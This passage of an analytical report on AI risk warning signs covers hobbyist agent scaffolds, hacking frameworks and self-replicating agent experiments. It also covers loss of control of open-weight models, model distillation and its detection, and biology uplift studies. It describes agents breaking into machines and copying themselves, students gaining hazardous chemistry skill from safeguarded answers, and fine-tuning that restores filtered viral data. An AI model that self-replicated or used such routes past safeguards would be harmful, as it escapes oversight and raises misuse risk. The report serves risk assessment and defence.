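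Its security problems grew almost as fast. *ASTELD* (2026) reports more than 100 security advisories within five months. People had left about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, and outsiders could have taken over more than 15,000 of them, about 3 per cent, through known flaws. Each of those copies might hold its owner's passwords and email.

Add-ons caused more trouble, because users can extend OpenClaw with "skills" written by other people, and some contain malicious code. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study that ran three security scanners on 67,453 submitted skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged as malicious, more than 80 per cent were flagged by only one, and just 0.69 per cent by all three. Ratings and download counts did not reliably identify malicious skills either.

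OpenClaw's variants had their own weaknesses. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that 113 of 205 test attacks succeeded against one variant, QClaw, including most attempts to steal passwords and keys.

OpenClaw was dangerous because of the access people gave it and the number of people who did so, not because it gave them a dangerous skill that the underlying models lacked. A capability test of those models would have missed both the access and the number of users. Anyone monitoring a project like this should ask what a stranger could do after taking over a typical copy, and how many copies there are.

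### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is a scaffold intended for penetration testing. It was free and open, with a notice telling people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September 2026 and withdrew the open version on 26 November. ThreatBook said it did so because attackers worldwide were using such tools, including CyberStrikeAI, at a speed and scale that had been unimaginable until recently. The company replaced the open version with a closed edition, available only to companies it has verified.

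The withdrawal came too late to stop the tool from spreading. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 forks (separate copies of the code), and some independent forks stayed online afterwards. ThreatBook could only warn people that these might be unsafe.

By then, attackers had used the tool against real organisations. Earlier in November, the security company Kaspersky had described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which CyberStrikeAI took over after the first break-in and helped the attackers gain control of whole networks. On 3 December, *Microsoft Links Linux Attack at Internet Provider to CyberStrikeAI* (Waqas, 2026) reported another case, in which intruders were querying an internet provider's subscriber records within seven minutes of their first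 command. That leaves a human security team very little time to react.

ARTEX, a similar framework, shows even more clearly how little a takedown may achieve. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after GitHub removed the project, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Some of the later ones may be old installations that moved to new addresses or that earlier scans missed, but the takedown didn't stop people from installing ARTEX.

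These frameworks mostly make known attacks easier to carry out. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that government agencies in the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. Italy's response team added that even loosely organised attackers could now achieve results that used to require skilled operators.

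### Which public signs are worth following

GitHub stars are a poor guide to how dangerous a project is. Criminals used CyberStrikeAI to break into networks, though it had only about 7,400 stars, less than a tenth as many as Auto-GPT. Forks are nearly as weak a sign of danger, but a large number of them suggests that a takedown will fail.

Demonstrations are weak evidence of capability because the maker chooses which run to publish. An evaluator can learn more by asking for the complete logs and the success rate over all attempts, or by running the software on a task its maker has never seen.

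A verified result on an unseen task is the best early sign. The curl flaws are a good example because independent experts confirmed them and no one could have known the answers in advance. Public lists of security flaws usually name the finder, so a watcher can look for small teams that suddenly find many more flaws or start finding them in well-defended software. These lists include only people who report what they find, so they miss criminals who keep their discoveries secret.

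Counts of exposed installations come later, but they show that people are running the software rather than just reading about it. The Swiss cybersecurity agency said in November that the number of AI agents reachable from the internet had almost doubled since October. Such counts are easy to misread because some installations belong to defenders, students or researchers who have set up decoys, and careful attackers hide theirs. The trend is usually more reliable than the total, provided the counting method hasn't changed.

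Use by attackers is the strongest evidence, but it arrives last and too late to warn the first victims. An early case can still help others, because a few groups often adopt a tool before it spreads more widely. As with criminal chatbots, investigators should record which model was running inside the framework.

A sensible routine is to test a project after its first verified result, or sooner if its developers claim a skill that current models lack, without waiting for it to become popular. The tester should change only the scaffold, keeping the model and budget the same, and use new tasks. Davidson and colleagues add that any such score is a lower bound, because somebody may build a better scaffold later. They recommend leaving a safety margin, for example by treating a model as capable of a dangerous task even if it succeeds only one time in ten.

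### Agents that copy themselves

The most alarming thing a hobbyist agent might do is self-replicate, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as setting up a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on another machine without human supervision. Self-replication is mainly a concern for open-weight models, because an agent running on a closed model can't copy weights that only the developer holds.

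An experiment that orders a model to copy itself measures only whether it can, not whether it would do so without being told. Researchers had already reported that an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70 per cent of the time when they gave it direct access to the target machine. Their test left out the hard part, which is gaining that access.

The May 2026 experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) combined the two steps by requiring agents to break into a machine and then set up a full working copy of themselves there. One of the open-weight models tested runs on a single data-centre graphics card.

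*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a self-spreading agent that researchers released into an isolated network of virtual machines. The agent ran on a model small enough for one graphics card. Individual agents often failed, but the surviving copies kept trying different targets until one attempt worked. A test that gives one agent one chance would therefore underestimate what a group could do.

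Neither result means that such an agent would spread far on the real internet. Its spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before somebody removes it. If the average is 1.5, one agent leads to about 58 copies in the tenth generation (1.5¹⁰). If defenders bring the average down to 0.9, the outbreak dies out. Fairly small changes in defence can therefore decide whether the agent keeps spreading, and a laboratory network can't show what the real average would be. Each copy also needs suitable hardware, which most office computers don't have.

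The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the evidence on self-replication speculative and conflicting. The review relies on two studies from 2025, one mildly positive and one mildly negative. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself without human help while also acquiring resources, avoiding detection and growing. The experiments from May and June strengthen the case that the separate skills exist, but they don't show an agent doing all of this at once.

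### Is there a plan for losing control of an open model?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's authority and people can't easily stop it. Some people in AI safety argue that nobody has a workable plan for losing control of an open-weight model. Most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to keep control and takes at least basic precautions. But a hobbyist may take no precautions, and somebody may release an agent on purpose.

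According to this argument, the usual fallback of restricting open models once the danger becomes clear would probably fail. Labs might not publish the first worrying signs, and experts have no agreed standard for what would count as one. If one developer held back, another could still publish. Any ban would have to work almost worldwide, and governments would have only a few months to impose it, because that is how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

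The main reply is that developers who take precautions will still have the strongest models, and defenders can use those models to find and stop weaker ones. This is plausible while the gap in capability lasts, but it also depends on defenders having access to the stronger models and acting quickly enough. The exposed copies of OpenClaw and ARTEX show how slowly people secure ordinary software.

Tse and colleagues include loss of control in the risk thresholds they adopt from a broader framework, but not in their list of risks that open release can worsen. They say there is no substantial evidence that the risk is greater with open release than with closed release, and they promise to add it if that changes. They are right that nobody has shown such an effect in the real world. But few people have looked for one, and Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes open-weight models itself.

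Even without a new experiment, we know that a developer could cut off a runaway agent's access to a closed model, but nobody could do that to an agent with its own copy of the weights. A better-founded position is that open release removes one important way of stopping a runaway agent, while the chance of such an agent appearing is still unknown.

The next sign to look for is an open-weight agent that keeps going through several generations in a realistic test, with active defenders and no human help. Researchers should run this test in an isolated network and publish the success rates without the working code. If an agent passed, the result would give defenders the kind of evidence that Tse and colleagues say is missing, before any real outbreak occurred.

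## How distillation spreads capability and how it is detected

A scaffold built around a closed model stops working when the developer closes the account. Distillation transfers some of the closed model's capability to another model, and whoever holds that model's weights keeps the capability after the account is closed. But collecting the training data can take a great many requests to the closed model, so the developer may notice the attempt before the new model exists.

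### From questions to a new model

Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model they train the "student". Suppose a small company wants a model that finds mistakes in spreadsheets. It first collects a few thousand faulty spreadsheets to use as questions. The choice of spreadsheets matters because the student will mostly learn what they cover.

The company then sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. This is one reason developers of closed models often hide the full reasoning.

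The next step is to throw away bad answers. If a program can check the answers, the training set can be better than the teacher's usual work. For example, a teacher that solves a problem 60 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in four tries (1 − 0.4⁴), assuming the tries are independent.

Finally, the company fine-tunes the student on the remaining questions and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more likely, which means reducing

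loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability the student assigned to token i, given the question and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 80 per cent adds 0.22.

A teacher can also write new tasks and mark the student's attempts at them. The company can use both for reinforcement learning.

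### How little data it can take

Alpaca used 52,000 training examples in 2023. In early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues reported a strong result in *s1* with 1,000. They began with about 59,000 questions, picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and collected reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They then fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre graphics cards, or about 7 card-hours, which would cost around $20 at $3 per card-hour.

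The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a hard school mathematics competition. The new model solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it think for longer. A thousand examples can't teach that much mathematics, so most likely Qwen had already learned it during its first training, on trillions of tokens, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length.

Since then, the biggest reported efforts have become far larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data now mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that this reinforcement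 learning produces the major gains in capability.

### Why it is cheap, and what gets lost

Distillation is cheap because others have already paid for the expensive parts. The student model is usually already pretrained, and the teacher's developer has funded the experiments that showed how to teach the skill. Epoch AI notes that AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, described the attraction as getting repeated use from one expensive query.

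Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can give a model broad abilities with several times less computation. The reduction can be much larger for one narrow skill. For the models distilled from R1, it was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems.

The smaller the student, the more it loses:

| Model | Weights used per token | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
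|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The science questions have four options, so the smallest student did only about 9 points better than guessing. But it scored 83.9 per cent on the easier mathematics problems, compared with 97.3 for R1. Someone who tested it only on those problems would think it had retained far more of R1's capability.

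Factual knowledge transfers badly to small models, as do skills that a model has to develop through its own trial and error. The teacher's safeguards may not transfer either, because a student learns to refuse only if its training includes refusals, and a distiller has little reason to keep them.

### A hazardous skill from harmless answers

A lab's refusals stop a distiller from getting dangerous answers by asking for them directly. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless answers could still give a model dangerous capabilities. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, asked a safeguarded frontier model ordinary questions in a field close to a hazardous area of chemistry. They fine-tuned open-weight models on the answers, then tested those models on eight hazardous tasks.

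They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the training closed:

gap recovered = (student after training − student before) / (unguarded frontier model − student before)

If a student model scored 1.0 before training and 1.8 afterwards, and the frontier model scored 3.0, the training would have recovered 40 per cent of the gap. The best student, Llama 3.3 70B, actually recovered about 39 per cent, and the smallest recovered 25 per cent. The students' refusals had been removed before training, so none of the gain came from greater willingness to answer.

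Most of the gain seems to have come from the teacher. Training on a similar amount of textbook material, or on answers the student had generated itself, helped little and sometimes lowered scores. Similarly written answers from more distant sciences helped much less, so style alone can't explain the gain.

Another AI model scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers one part at a time. Human specialists judged 120 pairs of answers, and the AI grader preferred the same answer as they did 88 per cent of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choices 72 per cent of the time. But when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the grader lowered the score for only about half of them. One such mistake can ruin a real procedure, so recovering 39 per cent of the gap in scores doesn't mean that someone is 39 per cent closer to making a weapon.

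Refusals reduced the gain but can't prevent it, because a safeguard usually checks one request at a time and every request here was harmless. In a separate comparison, training on openly hazardous answers recovered 51 per cent of the gap, while training on harmless ones recovered 34 per cent. The researchers also tried a much stricter filter, which refused 99.9 per cent of their first set of harmless questions. But they found other harmless questions that it allowed, and the student models gained about as much. A filter strict enough to prevent these gains would be useless to many chemistry students.

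In the most worrying result, Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 as the teacher, and the same student recovered 71 per cent of the original gap. A frontier lab's release can therefore increase the capability people could train into an open-weight model they already have. Anyone who tested such a model a year ago would need to repeat the worst-case test with a current teacher.

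### What a provider can see

A company that sells access to a closed model sees every request, along with the account, payment method and network address behind it. Anthropic used these records in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, to accuse three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of together making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Freifeld's Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

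| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and marking answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

Individual requests showed little sign of distillation. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. It became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

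Individual accounts in a distillation campaign can look ordinary. Alibaba's alleged campaign ran for 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer could easily send that many in a morning. To detect such a campaign, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

Large numbers of uniform prompts aren't enough evidence of distillation by themselves. An insurer might send 100,000 claims through one template with no interest in training a model. But it would normally use a few accounts in its own name, and its questions would concern its business rather than whichever skill is most valuable for training. By contrast, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

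Distillers can also buy a model's answers to other people's questions. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", services that resell access to American models to people in China. Some keep their customers' questions and answers and sell these records to companies that train models. The provider sees ordinary use, because the customers are doing their own ordinary work. Some resellers also secretly substitute cheaper models, so the records a company buys may come from a worse model than it paid for.

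Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions and that other companies had corroborated some of them. It traced some accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, a Washington think tank also critical of the accused companies, says that nobody has independently verified the counts.

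### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The American government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, its signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy.

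The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used, including 18 for Moonshot, among them Anthropic's Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure, arguing that it omits the cost of distilled data.

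They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The six companies didn't respond to requests for comment.

MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, lists three recommendations to American labs, including better detection and more sharing of evidence between model providers, cloud companies and resellers. Sharing matters because when a company splits its requests among four providers, each sees only part of the distillation campaign.

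The remaining recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. This could spoil a training set, but The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. It could also mislead an outside tester whose thousands of similar questions look like distillation. The agencies want providers to tell legitimate researchers about the alterations, but providers would first have to identify those researchers.

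### What an outsider can infer

Someone with only the finished model has much less evidence of distillation. A student may repeat phrases its teacher uses often, make the same unusual mistakes or even give the teacher's name as its own. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. That could have come from deliberate distillation, but the web already contained a lot of text from ChatGPT, and any model trained on the web would have been trained on some of it.

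Similar test scores are weaker evidence still, since two developers can reach the same level by different methods. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The advisory later made a similar accusation against Z.AI, GLM-5.2's developer, which makes Graphistry's guess more plausible but doesn't show that anyone could have established it from the model alone.

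Outsiders have learned more by reading what developers publish. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for the November article carried by AsiaOne. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. An earlier Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline in July, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military also use distillation widely to make small, specialised models.

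Such documents are strong evidence of the method because the people who used it wrote them. But they usually appear after the work is finished, and a company that has broken a provider's terms of service has good reason not to publish one.

### How much of the progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

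The volume of requests supports Washington's view more for some companies than for others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. Epoch AI thinks data on MiniMax's scale could meaningfully improve a model. Overall, it guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

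The timing fits Washington's view less well. On Epoch's general index, as SCSP reads the chart, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only 3 behind in January 2025. According to the advisory, the campaigns began in late 2024, near the end of that period. By November 2025, after the campaigns had grown, the gap had widened to about 9 points. Distillation may have kept the gap from widening further, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. SCSP says the narrowing doesn't establish a cause.

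A related dispute is whether distilled models are as good as they look. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that they perform comparably on selected benchmarks but don't match the original model's full performance. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also doubted that these models' abilities would hold up as providers got better at blocking distillation.

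Lebovic (2026) answered the memo the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. Z.AI's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, had beaten Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's ten penetration tests. The flaws in those tests were not public, so training on leaked answers is unlikely to explain the result. Lebovic accepts that ten tests don't cover everything a model can do, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1.

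A student can beat its teacher if its developer keeps only correct answers, combines several teachers or adds reinforcement learning. Lebovic's result therefore doesn't disprove the allegation that Z.AI distilled Opus. It shows that a distilled model need not be weaker than its source at everything, and a defender who assumed that a student's hacking ability stops at its teacher's level would be making a serious mistake.

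The answer also affects what governments can do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. They give particular attention to distillation because it may have a large influence and is easier to fix than some other sources. Uren is much less hopeful about fixing it, because students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for the grey market and would keep it going even without AI companies as customers.

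On present evidence, it is safer to describe distillation as one factor among several, though it was probably a large one for some companies. The US government may hold classified evidence for its stronger claim, but the published figures mostly show how much data companies collected and give little indication of how much that data improved their models.

### What a burst of extraction predicts

A provider can tell from a burst of requests which skill a developer wants and roughly when it is preparing a model, but not whether the training will work. The most frequent targets in Anthropic's account were coding and tool use. These matter for cyberattacks even if no request mentions hacking, because weak general skills held back OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss on its cyber tests. A provider that sees a rival collecting millions of examples of long software tasks has reason to expect a model that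 is better at breaking into networks.

The burst is less informative about how good the model will be. A distiller can copy only from models it can access, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A distiller using answers from weaker Claude models would also need reinforcement learning or other work to reach Mythos Preview's level.

A provider can detect distillation before the resulting model is released. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, says that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, before R1 came out in January 2025. The public learned of this activity only after R1 had become famous.

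Outsiders have usually learned of alleged distillation too late to prepare. The advisory's accusation against Z.AI came 84 days after the release of GLM-5.2. Alibaba's alleged campaign ended on 5 June 2026, and Reuters reported it 19 days later. Moonshot may be an exception. According to CyberScoop, Kratsios accused the company in June of having distilled Fable 5, and Kimi K3 didn't appear until 16 July.

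A provider that detects a distillation campaign could promptly tell AISI or CAISI which skill the campaign targeted, when it began and how large it was. Testers can't test a model before it exists, but the warning could help them choose which skills to test and have private tasks ready on launch day. The provider could share this information without publishing its detection methods or customers' requests.

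Small, narrow projects are much harder to catch. Kaunismaa and colleagues used only a few thousand harmless questions in most of their experiments, several thousand times fewer than the exchanges attributed to Alibaba. A provider that looks for industrial-scale traffic would probably miss a project that small. If it sees no burst of traffic, that is some evidence that no large company is copying its model, but it hardly lowers the chance that a small actor is training a model for a single dangerous task.

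## Warning signs in biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, the useful warning signs come from tests of what models can do and from the physical steps an attacker can't skip. Early cases of misuse can teach us about cyberattacks, because attackers try often and most attempts do limited damage. But a single biological attack could kill a great many people, so by the time anyone saw misuse, it would be too late for a warning. Investigators might also never learn which AI model had helped.

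Training compute is also a weak warning sign. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) estimates that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, a free model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. Models this small fall far below the compute thresholds written for general AI.

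### Helping novices and helping experts

A general language model can explain a method to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. It can predict what a change to a molecule will do or propose a new molecule, and is mainly useful to people who already know what to ask for and how to make the result. In September 2025, King and colleagues reported the first complete virus genomes designed with such a tool. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked, and the resulting viruses infect only bacteria.

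The two kinds of model call for different evidence.

| Model | Evidence | What would count as a warning | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Expert troubleshooting test | An open-weight model beats specialists on unpublished questions | Answering a question is easier than doing the work |
| General language model | Laboratory trial of novices | People with AI finish clearly more often than people without it | Trials are slow, and the models are old by the time results appear |
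| Design tool | Further training on data its maker left out | The tool matches the best specialist tools on a hazardous task | The score may have little to do with harm |
| Either | Laboratory test of new designs | Many designs work with little expert help | A harmless task may be easier than a harmful one |

Chemistry fits this scheme less well because a user can make an ordinary drug-discovery tool hazardous by changing its goal, as the 2022 experiment with a reversed toxicity filter showed. The tool gains no new capability that a tester could find.

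### Test scores and a laboratory trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many questions in such tests are now too easy to separate one model from another. Recent gains were mostly on difficult questions that they think matter for real-world risk. Someone tracking open-weight models should therefore follow scores on the hard questions separately.

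Models also help beginners with biology problems that are worked on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

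The largest laboratory trial gave a much less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

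Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the group with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

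So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and about 40 per cent of the AI group to complete them. At the completion rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

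### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described how even state weapons programmes with money and trained scientists struggled to pass this knowledge on. The trial seems to support the sceptics. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI users thought less of the help they were getting as the weeks went by. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

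Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records and reached a different view of why people had failed. One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate at the bench was therefore 41 per cent (12 ÷ 29), about double the 21 per cent that the original count implies (12 ÷ 56).

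The models had often given bad advice at this step, but the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried avoided several of the same mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. Newer models should help more if bad advice held people back, but not if the problem was a lack of manual skill. The reanalysis can't fully separate these explanations, because the 29 people who planned well may also have been the most careful at the bench.

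SecureBio scientists also dispute the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial supports part of this. About 62 per cent of participants learned to grow cells within eight weeks, and most of them had never done it before. But only 9 of 153 completed the core tasks, so learning the separate techniques is evidently much easier than getting a series of them to work.

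The sceptics were right about untrained people using mid-2025 models, but their case weakens as the models' advice improves. It also applies less to people with some training, who already have part of the skill that untrained people lack and are likely to benefit from good advice sooner. No controlled laboratory trial of people with some training seems to have been published.

Repeating the trial with current models would provide the most informative sign available. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as successful. This estimate is only a judgement, and the study's forecasters had expected far more people to finish the first trial than did, but it gives the next trial a result to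 be compared with.

Trials are slow, though. Hong and colleagues published their results 237 days after the first session, which is longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up. A quicker check is to ask each strong open-weight model, on the day of its release, the questions that the 2025 models got wrong. If it answers them correctly, anyone who downloads it faces one fewer known obstacle.

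### Putting back what the makers left out

Some developers of open-weight design tools remove hazardous data before training. The best-known case is Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Several teams have since tested whether further training on those genomes restores the missing ability.

They mostly measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next letter in a sequence:

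perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives 4.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 virus genomes that had been withheld from its original training data, and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, it fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. In March 2026 Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the main experiment over a weekend with help from Anthropic's Claude Code. The repeat cost about $760, and Claude never refused a request.

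| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on viruses used in training | Perplexity on unseen viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, before | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Black and colleagues, control | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Black and colleagues, after | 2.16 | 3.55 |
| Lukosiute, before | 3.61 | 3.60 |
| Lukosiute, after | 2.44 | 3.09 |

Memorisation could explain the dramatic results in the second column. On unseen viruses, the gains were small enough in both experiments that chance could explain them. Black and colleagues tried a harder test, predicting a property relevant to misuse in a virus the model had never seen. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the retrained model scored 0.59 and a purpose-built public tool scored 0.8.

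How much ability a model recovers depends heavily on how closely the new data match the target. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that Evo 2 learned to predict a withheld species after training on the species' close relatives for less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card. Training for much longer on more distant relatives helped a little in one virus family and made no significant difference in another.

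None of these experiments could show how good Evo 2 would have been without the filtering, because its makers never trained that version. The most recent study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), compares filtered and unfiltered versions of a different protein model, ESM-2. At each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the team trained some copies from scratch on all the data and others without viral proteins.

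Filtering worked as intended at first. The filtered models were worse with viral proteins and about as good as before with everything else, and the gap grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data closed the gap almost completely, and it cost less than $80 even for the largest model. By a standard rule of thumb, the fine-tuning took less than half a per cent of the computation used in the original training. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, most of which is public for proteins.

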